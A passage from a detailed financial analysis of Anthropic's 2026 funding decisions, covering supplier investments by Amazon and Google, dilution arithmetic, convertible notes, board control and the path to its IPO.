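| Microsoft, minimum | $44.9 billion |
| These five together | about $551 billion |
| Other contracts needed to reach Tully's total | about $79 billion |
| Tully's total | $630 billion |
| Further TPU capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion |
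| Total with that capacity | $755–780 billion |

The result is close enough to $800 billion to make this reconstruction plausible, though Parekh may have counted some smaller contracts differently.

Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases add up to about $430 billion, so they could account for nearly all of it if the leases are also non-cancellable. The SpaceX contract would be the largest part of the rest.

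Rijo reports that the amended S-1 of 2 November lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. The total includes contracts signed after 30 September. By Sean's figures, only about 8% of it is due within twelve months of that date.

These totals are not directly comparable to Anthropic's cash in April, because they mix firm minimums with maximums that Anthropic may never pay, and many of the contracts came later.

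### What Amazon and Google paid for their shares

On 20 April Anthropic announced that Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, was investing another $5 billion that day and up to $20 billion more in the future. Anthropic also committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon confirmed the spending commitment in its announcement.

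The further $20 billion appears to have two parts. Zinner describes up to $15 billion of financing, released in $5 billion steps as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity. The other $5 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report, is an option for Amazon to invest in Anthropic's future funding rounds. Amazon may choose not to use it, so Anthropic could not count on the full $20 billion.

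Google's investment became public on 24 April. Anthropic told Bloomberg that Google was committing $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation and would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google confirmed Bloomberg's report to PYMNTS. Reuters reported that the money would help pay for a major expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity.

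The S-1 makes the $40 billion look less certain. According to Zinner, until December 2030 Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. If Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the IPO, the $20 billion shrinks by up to $10 billion. Rijo, working from the contracts attached to the filing, says $30 billion depends on revenue targets. Google's option is the same size as the $10 billion difference between the two figures but doesn't explain it, because in Zinner's account the option reduces the $20 billion.

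Amazon and Anthropic did not give a valuation in their announcements. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) reports that Amazon invested its $5 billion at the same $350 billion valuation as Google. The prospectus helps check this because, according to Zinner, it shows that both companies bought Series G-2 preferred shares, a non-voting type from the February round. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private company shares, lists G-2 at $259.14 a share, the same price as the G-1 shares sold in that round.

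So both suppliers seem to have paid the February price, even though Anthropic later counted $15 billion from cloud companies in its Series H total. Forge's price, which matches February's, also suggests that the $350 billion at which Google invested in April was the pre-money valuation from February. If that figure had included the cash from Series G, Google would have paid about 8% less per share than the February investors did.

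An $800 billion pre-money offer works out to about $546 a share. At that price, the shares that Amazon and Google bought for $15 billion would have cost $31.6 billion, so Anthropic gave up about $16.6 billion compared with the April offers.

### Why Anthropic might accept the lower price

The timing of the deal best explains Google's price. Zinner reports that Anthropic and Google signed the share agreement in March. The February price was then only weeks old, and no one had yet reported an $800 billion offer. If that's right, Anthropic was completing an existing deal in late April, not choosing Google's $350 billion valuation over one of $800 billion.

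The March date for the share purchase is somewhat uncertain because it comes only from Zinner's article, whose byline includes a "Beacon Bot". But it fits the other contracts, since Anthropic signed its cloud contract with Google that month and the Broadcom notes took effect on 31 March. The companies may therefore have negotiated the computing and the investment as one package.

Timing is a weaker explanation for Amazon, which signed in April. Amazon and Anthropic can hardly have negotiated a ten-year contract worth over $100 billion in the few days after the Business Insider story, so they may well have settled the share price earlier. But Anthropic knew before signing what other investors would pay, and could probably have tried to renegotiate the price.

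Computing capacity is a better reason in Amazon's case. When announcing the deal, Anthropic acknowledged that its growth had put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and that reliability had suffered at peak hours. It expected the deal to bring useful capacity within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. A venture firm could have paid more per share, but Anthropic would still have had to find a supplier with spare machines.

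The discount is also small compared with the contracts. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google, so it would recover the $16.6 billion if the packages cut the price of that computing by about 7%. In practice the saving would need to be somewhat larger, because it would arrive over many years. Getting capacity sooner could be worth more than a lower price. Anthropic was bringing in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing that spring, and it would have lost some of those sales if it had run short of machines.

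Anthropic removed chip prices from the contracts it published, so it is impossible to tell whether it got a better price. This explanation is also open to doubt because a customer promising $110 billion has a lot of bargaining power and should not need to sell cheap shares to get computing, unless computing was very scarce. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for short-term contracts in the third quarter suggests that it was.

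The third possible reason is that Amazon and Google received no votes. According to the S-1, the holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock are mainly "strategic business partners". *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the ownership limits at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, although Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own limit. These terms matter especially for Google, which develops competing models and would otherwise gain a say in running a rival.

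But the lack of votes can't explain a discount of more than half. Anthropic sold the non-voting G-2 shares at the same price as G-1 in February, so if G-1 carried votes, investors apparently didn't ask for a discount to give them up. Anthropic could also have offered non-voting shares to the venture firms. The voting terms probably made Anthropic more comfortable taking money from suppliers, without much affecting the price.

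Most likely, Google's price dated from March, and Amazon's was part of a package in which capacity mattered more than the share price. In such a package, Anthropic may have accepted a lower share price in return for better computing terms, so the $350 billion valuation is weak evidence of what the company thought it was worth.

These deals weaken the claim that Anthropic refused because it did not want more cash, but they also made refusing easier by providing money to help pay some of its new bills. By 20 April Anthropic had $5 billion from Amazon and was about to receive, or had just received, $10 billion from Google. It could also pay up to $42 billion of rent in notes and draw on further supplier financing as it grew.

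Anthropic might lose access to some of this financing when it most needed the money. For example, Google can defer the part that depends on revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Cash from an ordinary investor would already be in the bank. A cautious manager could therefore still have wanted a large funding round in April, even with the supplier deals in place.

### The circular financing criticism

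Some critics object to suppliers investing in their own customers because the money can return to the supplier. *The Second Ring of the AI Funding Web* (pq-cybarg, 2026), an anonymous web page, describes a cloud company investing cash in Anthropic, Anthropic spending the cash on that company's cloud, and the cloud company recording the spending as revenue. The page calls Google's relationship with Anthropic "the cleanest circular structure".

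Sales of this kind may make demand for computing look stronger than it is, because the supplier has in effect paid for its own sales. Other companies may build data centres in response. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could also lose both a large customer and much of the value of its stake in the company.

Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic stock, and by 30 September it valued its whole Anthropic position at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

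The suppliers' money covers only a small part of what Anthropic owes them. At the average yearly rates, Amazon's $5 billion would pay for about five and a half months of Anthropic's contract with Amazon, and Google's $10 billion for about seven months of its contract with Google. Even if the suppliers eventually invested all they had announced, Amazon's new money would cover 23% of its contract's minimum and Google's 33%. Customers would have to pay for most of the rest, and so far they have, since Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing costs in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

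That reply is incomplete, because some of the revenue involves the suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon sell Claude to their own customers. Most of that money presumably comes from outside businesses that have a real use for Claude, so it isn't circular. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. It is hard to say how much of the revenue is fully independent of them without knowing how much they spend.

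Critics of circular financing also worry that it inflates valuations. A supplier that profits from selling computing to Anthropic can afford to pay more for Anthropic's shares than an investor who gets only the shares. In April the suppliers paid less than half the price outside investors were offering, so their purchases can't have pushed the price up to $800 billion.

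## How selling new shares dilutes existing owners

The second explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic wanted to avoid diluting its existing owners. This fits poorly with the investments Amazon and Google made in April, which gave them more than twice as much of Anthropic per dollar as investors would have received at an $800 billion valuation. To test the explanation, we need to work out how much dilution the offers would have caused and whether it would have cost anyone money.

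### The formula

Suppose a company has N shares and agrees with investors on a pre-money valuation of V. Each share then costs V ÷ N, so investors who put in M receive N × M ÷ V new shares. The company now has N + (N × M ÷ V) shares in total. Dividing the new shares by that total gives the new investors' fraction of the company:

M ÷ (V + M)

N cancels out, so the number of shares the company started with doesn't matter. V + M is the post-money valuation. Every earlier owner keeps V ÷ (V + M) of their old percentage, however large or small it was.

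In Series G, Anthropic raised $30 billion (M) at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money (V), so the new investors got 30 ÷ 380, or 7.9% of the company. Someone who owned 2% beforehand and bought nothing in the round owned 1.84% afterwards. Nobody reported how much money investors were offering in April, so the table uses $30 billion, the same amount as in February, and $50 billion, to show a larger round.

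| New money | Pre-money valuation | New investors own | A 2% stake becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (Series G) | $350 billion | 7.9% | 1.84% |
| $30 billion | $800 billion | 3.6% | 1.93% |
| $50 billion | $350 billion | 12.5% | 1.75% |
| $50 billion | $800 billion | 5.9% | 1.88% |

If the $800 billion was a post-money figure, $50 billion would have bought slightly more, 6.25%.

An owner can avoid dilution by buying enough of the new shares to keep the same percentage. Large investors often negotiate a right to do this. Employees usually have neither the right nor the money, so dilution falls mostly on employees, founders and smaller investors.

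### When a smaller percentage costs money

A smaller percentage isn't necessarily worth less. At the agreed price, the 2% owner's stake was worth $7 billion before Series G. The round added $30 billion in cash to the company, raising its value to $380 billion, so the owner's 1.84% stake was still worth $7 billion afterwards.

Owners lose money only if the company sells the shares for less than they are worth. Call the company's true value before the round W. After the round the company is worth W + M, and the earlier owners hold V ÷ (V + M) of it. Subtracting the value of that holding from W gives their combined loss:

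(W − V) × M ÷ (V + M)

When a company sells new shares at too low a valuation, its existing owners lose the shortfall in the valuation multiplied by the new investors' percentage. If Anthropic had sold $50 billion of shares at $800 billion when it was worth $1 trillion, its owners would have lost 5.9% of $200 billion, or about $11.8 billion, and the new investors would have gained the same amount. A 2% owner's stake would have fallen from $20 billion to about $19.8 billion, a loss of 1.2%. The percentage is small because the company would have sold only a small part of itself at the low price.

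By the same formula, if Anthropic was really worth $600 billion, its existing owners would instead have gained $11.8 billion at the new investors' expense. Anyone at the company who thought $800 billion was too high had a good financial reason to sell as many shares as investors would buy.

Nobody can observe W. The calculation also assumes that each dollar raised adds exactly one dollar to the company's value. If Anthropic could have spent the money on computing that brought in far more than it cost, the owners might have come out ahead even at a somewhat low share price. They would have lost value even at a fair price if Anthropic had wasted the money.

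New investors in private companies also usually get preferred shares. If someone buys the company, a preferred holder can either take back the shares' original purchase price ahead of ordinary shareholders or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds. Forge lists these basic terms for Anthropic's rounds. Another $50 billion of such claims would have hurt employees only if Anthropic had later sold itself for a small fraction of $800 billion.

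### Why dilution is a weak explanation by itself

At the April price, Anthropic could have raised money with much less dilution than in February. To raise $1 billion in February, it had to issue about 3.9 million shares at $259.14 each. At $800 billion pre-money, or about $546 a share, it would have needed only 1.8 million. Raising $30 billion would have diluted existing owners by 3.6%, compared with 7.9% for the same sum in February.

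The company's other decisions that spring don't suggest a strong dislike of dilution either. Amazon and Google invested $15 billion at the February price, which bought about 58 million shares, or roughly 3.8% of the company. At the April price, the same sum would have bought about 1.8%. Then in May Anthropic sold at least another 6.7% through Series H. If Amazon's and Google's shares count towards that round but were sold at the February price, as seems likely, the round's total is nearer 8.7%.

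Anthropic also gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If Anthropic created new shares for this gift, it diluted its other owners almost as much as a $50 billion share sale in April would have, without raising any cash.

Some earlier owners may have wanted a pause in dilution, since Series G and the supplier deals had together reduced their stakes by about 11% in ten weeks. Any such pause would have been short, given what happened in May.

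Dilution alone doesn't explain the refusal. Anthropic's managers may have thought they didn't need the money and so had no reason to sell even a small part of the company, but the size of the computing contracts makes that hard to accept. Or they may have thought the company was worth more than $800 billion, and that by waiting they could raise the same amount with fewer shares. In that case, they objected to the price rather than to dilution itself.

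### Shares already promised to employees

Technology companies pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has stayed long enough. Both dilute existing owners when they become shares.

Investors normally count promised shares as if they already existed, and the total is called the fully diluted share count. Dividing February's $380 billion valuation by the share price of $259.14 gives about 1.47 billion shares. If that is a fully diluted count, an investor paying $546 a share in April would have bought a percentage that already allowed for the shares promised up to then. Later grants would dilute the new investor along with everyone else.

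These later grants diluted existing owners only modestly compared with a funding round. Anthropic's operating loss in the first quarter was about $1.1 billion larger than its adjusted loss because it included pay in shares and non-cash donations. At the February price, $1.1 billion is about 4 million shares, or 0.3% of the company. The true number of shares was probably higher, because accountants generally value shares given as pay at their price when they are granted, and Anthropic's price had been much lower in earlier years.

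### The convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. It suits a young company that is hard to value, because the lender can invest now and leave the share price to be set in a later funding round. In return, the lender often gets a discount on that round's price or a cap on the price it pays.

Amazon was a large lender of this kind. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that it had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. It converted some of these notes into non-voting preferred shares in early 2025 and more in early 2026. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had raised the value of its Anthropic holdings because of Series G and the note conversion. On 31 March 2026, Amazon valued its remaining notes at $42.2 billion, including a $36.3 billion gain, so it had paid about $5.9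 billion for them.

Forge's list of share prices can be used to work out how many shares those notes represented. It shows the main Series H shares at $589.01 and two smaller classes at $50.48 and $20.93. Investors could have paid those two lower prices in May 2026 only under an older agreement. The $50.48 price is exactly 10% below the $56.09 that investors paid in early 2025, which looks like a lender's discount. The $20.93 price also appears in three earlier rounds and may be a fixed price ceiling from Anthropic's first notes.

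Together the two classes have 163.4 million shares. At the February price of $259.14 they would be worth $42.3 billion, almost exactly what Amazon thought its notes were worth on 31 March. Forge does not link these shares to Amazon, but the match is too close to be likely by chance. (Forge files them under the May round, whereas Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon's notes converted when the company went public. Anthropic may have created the share classes in May and filled them later.)

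If this is right, Amazon paid less than $6 billion for remaining notes that amounted to roughly a tenth of Anthropic. In April, new investors would have received 5.9% of the company for $50 billion. Most of that difference reflects the risk Amazon took when Anthropic was small, so it doesn't show that the notes were a mistake. But it gave Anthropic's managers a clear example of how expensive early funding can look once a company has grown.

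Amazon's financing arrangement of April 2026 lets Anthropic draw money by issuing more convertible notes, or ordinary shares once it has listed. The arrangement expires 30 months after a listing.

### A $72.4 billion loss with no cash leaving

The notes are also the main reason Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The press reported this figure before the public filing. AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), a Reuters story based on a draft prospectus, attributed the loss largely to a rise in the value of bonds convertible into shares. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) Nolan puts the accounting charge for the notes at $72.4 billion.

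A rising share price can cause a company to record a loss. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that its lender can exchange for 10 million shares. At $100 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion, and the debt appears in the accounts at about that amount. If the share price then rises to $500, the shares are worth $5 billion. A company that reports its notes at current value has to raise the debt to $5 billion and record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. When the lender converts the note, the debt disappears and the company issues the 10 million shares, as it had always expected to.

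The same method gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's charge. Its share price rose by about $330 between Series G and Series H. Multiplying that by the 163.4 million shares that seem to belong to Amazon's notes gives $53.9 billion, about three quarters of the charge. The rest might come from notes held by other investors, or from a further rise in the estimated share price by the end of June.

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
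|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Charge for convertible notes | $72.4 billion |
| Everything else | about $7.6 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

Meanwhile, Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash. Mowshowitz therefore puts "loss" in quotation marks and says that it came from the stock going up and that the notes were "already de facto converted". He is right that the charge shows almost nothing about whether the business was making money. But it does measure value that the other shareholders gave up to Amazon, which had the right to shares worth tens of billions of dollars more than it had paid. They had agreed to this when Anthropic issued the notes, and the value of their own shares had risen too.

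In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its Anthropic investments. The similarity to the $53.9 billion above is probably a coincidence, because Amazon excludes changes in the notes' value from its profit until it converts the notes. Most of the income presumably came from the rise in value of the preferred shares it already held.

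The charge probably wasn't why Anthropic refused, because it went ahead with a round in May at a higher price, which produced an even bigger charge. A round at $800 billion would have raised the value of Amazon's notes by about $47 billion, and a company preparing to publish its accounts might have wanted to avoid that.

### The employee share sale

Just before the April offers became public, Anthropic arranged a tender offer that gave some employees a chance to sell shares. In a tender offer, investors offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price for a limited time. This kind of secondary sale doesn't dilute other owners because it transfers existing shares. If an employee sells 1,000 shares to a fund, the total number of shares and every other owner's percentage stay the same.

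Anthropic's IPO offered 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 956.4 million new shares sold by the company and 23.6 million sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). The new shares raised roughly $79 billion for Anthropic before fees and diluted its owners. The existing holders received about $2 billion, and their sales diluted no one because they created no new shares.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 4 February that Anthropic planned to let employees sell shares. Its source put the valuation at $350 billion or more before new money, the same as in the funding round Anthropic was then negotiating. If the final price matched the round's, employees got about $259 a share.

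*Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), TenderOffer.co's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that the sale closed in the week of 7 April and that several investors got fewer shares than they wanted because employees offered fewer than the programme could buy. It also says that the programme closed without amendment, which suggests that Anthropic did not raise the price to attract more sellers. The total amount of stock sold is unclear.

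Staff probably held back shares because they thought a $350 billion valuation was too low. The company had just announced a revenue run rate of more than $30 billion, over twice the figure behind the February price, and employees could see how busy they were. They may also have wanted to put off a tax bill or wait for a listing that would let them sell whenever they liked, and some may have had all the money they needed.

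This is decent evidence that by April people inside Anthropic had come to think the February price was too low. It is much weaker evidence that they thought the same of $800 billion. An employee who refused to sell at $259 might gladly have sold at $546, but there was no tender at that price to test this. Employees also didn't decide whether the company would issue new shares.

The tender may help explain where the offers came from. Investors who couldn't get as much Anthropic stock as they wanted still had money to spend, and reports of offers to buy new shares from the company appeared about a week later. Some of the bidders may have been the same firms, but that is only a guess.

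### Whether new investors could have threatened control

Owning part of a company is different from controlling it, and founders sometimes turn down money because they fear losing votes rather than ownership. At Anthropic, the main protection against losing control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors but gives it no claim on profits. Existing trustees choose new trustees.

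According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It had not yet filled all four seats when the first offers arrived. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on 14 April, the same day that Business Insider first reported the offers. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Despite the timing, the appointment was probably not a response to the bidders, because the trust had already had the right to the fourth seat for about two months.

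The other three seats belonged to shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) sets out the rules in the company's charter as they stood shortly before the IPO:

- Holders of common stock, mainly founders and employees, elected two directors. These were Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.
- Holders of voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
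- The trust elected four, although one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

If the same split applied in April, a new investor buying preferred shares could have voted on only one of seven board seats, along with every earlier investor who held voting shares. Even a group that bought all the voting preferred stock could not have elected a majority of the board. The sale would not have weakened the founders' control of the two seats elected by common stockholders, because preferred holders did not vote on those.

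Shareholders also could not easily have removed the trust. As loops reads the charter, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The agreement governing the trust was not public, but loops presumes that it lets a very large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. An investor with 5.9% of the company might have had some influence on such a vote, but could not have come close to forcing the result.

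This picture is incomplete because it relies on a charter that Anthropic amended in September. loops notes that some earlier versions gave the preferred holders' director a say over certain matters listed in a secret agreement. An investor offering tens of billions of dollars could also have asked for a board seat or a veto over particular decisions. Those rights come from a contract and don't depend much on the size of the investor's stake. Such demands would be a reason to reject certain terms, and Anthropic had enough bidders to look for others who didn't make them. It could also have insisted on non-voting shares like those of Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the IPO.

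The founders' position became much safer at the IPO, when Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. With it, the founders can on their own elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but they can't elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on a limited set of matters.

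Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder held about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, which is about 1.4% of the company each, or 10% for all seven. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Without Class F, their voting power would have shrunk each time they gave away shares or the company raised funding. The Class F share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

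None of this was in force in April, so in principle the founders had more reason to worry about dilution then than they would later. But a $50 billion round would have reduced a combined stake of 10% only to 9.4%. That seems unlikely to be why Anthropic turned down the offers, especially if the founders were already planning a share that would give them voting power regardless of how much they owned.

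## How preparing for a stock market listing bears on a private round

By mid-April Anthropic had been preparing for an IPO for more than four months. A private round shortly before a listing can make the listing harder, so its managers might have turned investors away even if they liked the price. But Anthropic closed a $65 billion private round on 28 May, four days before submitting its draft S-1, and any version of this explanation has to account for that.

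### The listing plan as of mid-April

In early December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had chosen the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare an IPO that could come as soon as 2026. *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) notes that the firm had worked on the listings of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft. Anthropic had also discussed a listing with large investment banks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not decided whether or when to go public.

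The plan became more definite in late March. On 26 March The Information reported that executives were considering a fourth-quarter IPO and that some bankers expected it to raise more than $60 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*. Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) followed within hours. Its sources said Anthropic had held early talks with banks about leading roles in the IPO, and that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were likely candidates.

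So when the April offers arrived, Anthropic could hope to raise twice as much from an IPO about six months later as it had in Series G. That made a private round less necessary, but the company could not count on the money, because it had not committed to a date and a fall in share prices could have prevented new listings.

The plan may also help explain why Anthropic said nothing about the offers. US securities law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. A company hoping to list in October would have been unwise to discuss in April whether it was worth $800 billion. But private companies often decline to comment on funding talks even when they aren't planning an IPO.

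### From the draft S-1 to the first day of trading

A company can submit the first draft of its registration statement confidentially, so that SEC staff can ask for changes before competitors and investors see it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so. The short announcement cited Rule 135, which lets a company give basic notice of a planned offering. Anthropic said the draft "gives us the option to go public" and that the IPO would depend on market conditions.

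Two days later, PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had chosen its lead banks and that JPMorgan was also involved. By July the banks were gauging investors' interest in a debut as soon as October, according to Quartz (2026). On 1 October, *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the target had slipped by a few weeks.

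| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic announces Series H |
| 1 June | Confidential draft S-1 |
| 26 October | Public S-1 |
| 2 November | First amendment, with third-quarter results |
| 10 November | Second amendment; roadshow begins, at $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | IPO price set at $83 a share |
| 19 November | Trading begins on Nasdaq |

A company that first files a confidential draft must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which managers present the company to possible buyers of its shares. Anthropic's roadshow began exactly 15 days after it published its S-1.

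Anthropic and its existing holders first offered 825 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). At $74, the middle of the price range, the sale would have raised about $61 billion, close to what bankers had expected in March. They eventually sold 980 million shares at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion, a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

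*Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) had mentioned speculation that Anthropic might seek about $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. The IPO and the $26 billion private sale alongside it totaled about $107 billion, but the valuation was only $1.5 trillion. AP noted that the price was still above the expected range, despite worries about an AI bubble and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

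The shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows.

Finance researchers call a first-day rise in the share price underpricing, because the company might have been able to charge more. Anthropic sold about 956.4 million new shares for $14.17 each below their first-day closing price, or roughly $13.6 billion in total. Some underpricing is normal, since investors want a reward for buying shares with no trading history.

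### The price an IPO has to beat

Securities law did not prevent Anthropic from selling shares privately in April. Companies generally can't advertise a private sale to the public, so the SEC has rules on when a private sale and a public one count as a single offering. Under its Rule 152, a private sale completed before a registered offering begins generally counts as separate. The difficulties of raising money privately before a listing are mostly commercial, starting with the price.

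A private round sets a valuation that people will compare with the IPO price. Late investors expect a listing to reward them for holding shares they can't easily sell. If the IPO price is lower than what they paid, they start as public shareholders with a loss, and employees learn that their shares are worth less than they had thought. The next buyers may well ask why the valuation fell.

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, calculated how much free cash flow Anthropic would need for its IPO to justify the $965 billion valuation from May. He assumed that shareholders want a 12% annual return and that free cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. On those assumptions, each dollar of yearly free cash flow in 2030 supports about $11 of value then, because 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) is 11.1. Discounting that value back to 2026, he found that Anthropic would need free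 cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. That would take revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, or seven to nine times its run rate in mid-2026.

His base case was lower, at $550 billion to $875 billion. The April price of $800 billion falls within that range, and the May price is above it. If Anthropic's managers feared setting a price that the IPO could not beat, they had more reason to refuse in May than in April.

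By Rolfes' figures, however, sales had grown faster than the valuation. The May price was 20.5 times run-rate revenue, compared with about 27 times for the April offers, so IPO investors might have found $965 billion in May easier to accept than $800 billion in April. That seems right, but it means the problem was the size of the offers, and the listing only gave Anthropic a reason to care about it.

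The IPO price of $83 was well above the May Series H price, after adjusting for an apparent share split. Series H investors paid $589.01 a share, but the number of shares then rose about tenfold, which suggests that Anthropic split each share into ten. Such a split would reduce the Series H price to $58.90, making the IPO price 41% higher. Even the bottom of the first price range, $70, was 19% higher.

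### Clauses that protect late investors

Investors who buy shortly before an IPO may ask for protection in case it goes badly. Cynthia Clarfield Hess of the law firm Fenwick told Business Insider that these terms were getting attention because some private rounds were priced so high that the IPO price could be lower.

A blocking right lets an investor stop the company from listing below the price of the private round, or sometimes below that price plus a premium. Fenwick found blocking rights in 30% of the deals it studied from 2017 and in 36% of those from the first half of 2018. If markets fell over the summer before a planned October IPO, the holder of such a right could hold up the listing or ask for something in return for allowing it.

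Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists. A ratchet lets the IPO go ahead at a low price and compensates the investor by converting each preferred share into more ordinary shares.

The payments company Square agreed to a ratchet of this kind with its Series E investors, who put in $150 million. At the IPO price their shares were worth only $87 million. The clause guaranteed them a 20% return, so Square had to issue extra shares to bring the total to $180 million, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016). Renaissance Capital values the extra shares at $93 million. Kuhn mentions Singapore as one of the protected investors. Singapore's state fund GIC co-led Anthropic's February round, but that doesn't show that it asked Anthropic for the same protection.

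Many investors get a weaker form of protection, called weighted-average. It lowers the price at which their preferred shares convert according to how many cheap shares the company sells:

new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually bought. If the company sells only a few shares below the old price, B and C are small compared with A, and the conversion price hardly changes.

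Suppose investors had put $50 billion into Anthropic in April at $800 billion pre-money, or about $546 a share, and an October IPO had then raised $60 billion at a share price 25% lower. The table shows what each clause would have given them if it had applied to the IPO. The figures leave out the further fall in the share price that the extra shares would cause.

| Clause | Extra shares | Value of extra shares | Value of the investors' whole stake |
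|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | none | $37.5 billion |
| Weighted-average | 2.0 million | $0.8 billion | $38.3 billion |
| Ratchet, money back | 30.5 million | $12.5 billion | $50.0 billion |
| Ratchet, 20% return | 55.0 million | $22.5 billion | $60.0 billion |

The extra shares would dilute Anthropic's other owners. In the last row, those owners would give up about 3% of the company when its share price had already fallen.

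Some ratchets also become more expensive with time. The software company ServiceTitan agreed to one that would apply if it listed below $84.57 a share. Two by Two explains that the guarantee compounded, which put pressure on the company to list soon. At a hypothetical rate of 10% a year, a $546 guarantee would grow to about $600 after one year. Such a clause would not have suited a company that wanted to choose its own listing date.

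The terms of a private round also vary with the kind of investor. *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* finds that rounds with mutual funds come with stronger IPO-related rights and stronger redemption rights, which let an investor demand its money back. Mutual funds need investments they can sell, and a disappointing IPO hurts them. Business Insider described the April bidders as venture capital firms, which might have cared less about such rights.

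None of the reporting on the April offers mentions a ratchet or a blocking right. If a bidder demanded strong protection, Anthropic had a good reason to turn that bidder down, but with several offers it could probably have found a less demanding investor. A ratchet would also have been riskier in May, when the IPO would have had to beat a higher price.

### Employee awards, disclosure and managers' time

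A private round also affects how a company values the shares and options it gives to staff. Under section 409A of the US tax code, an employee can face early tax and a 20% penalty if the company grants options with an exercise price below the shares' fair value. Companies therefore pay for an independent appraisal, which they can normally rely on for up to a year unless something important changes, such as a new funding round. Before an IPO, SEC staff tend to ask why a company valued recent awards at much less than the expected IPO price.

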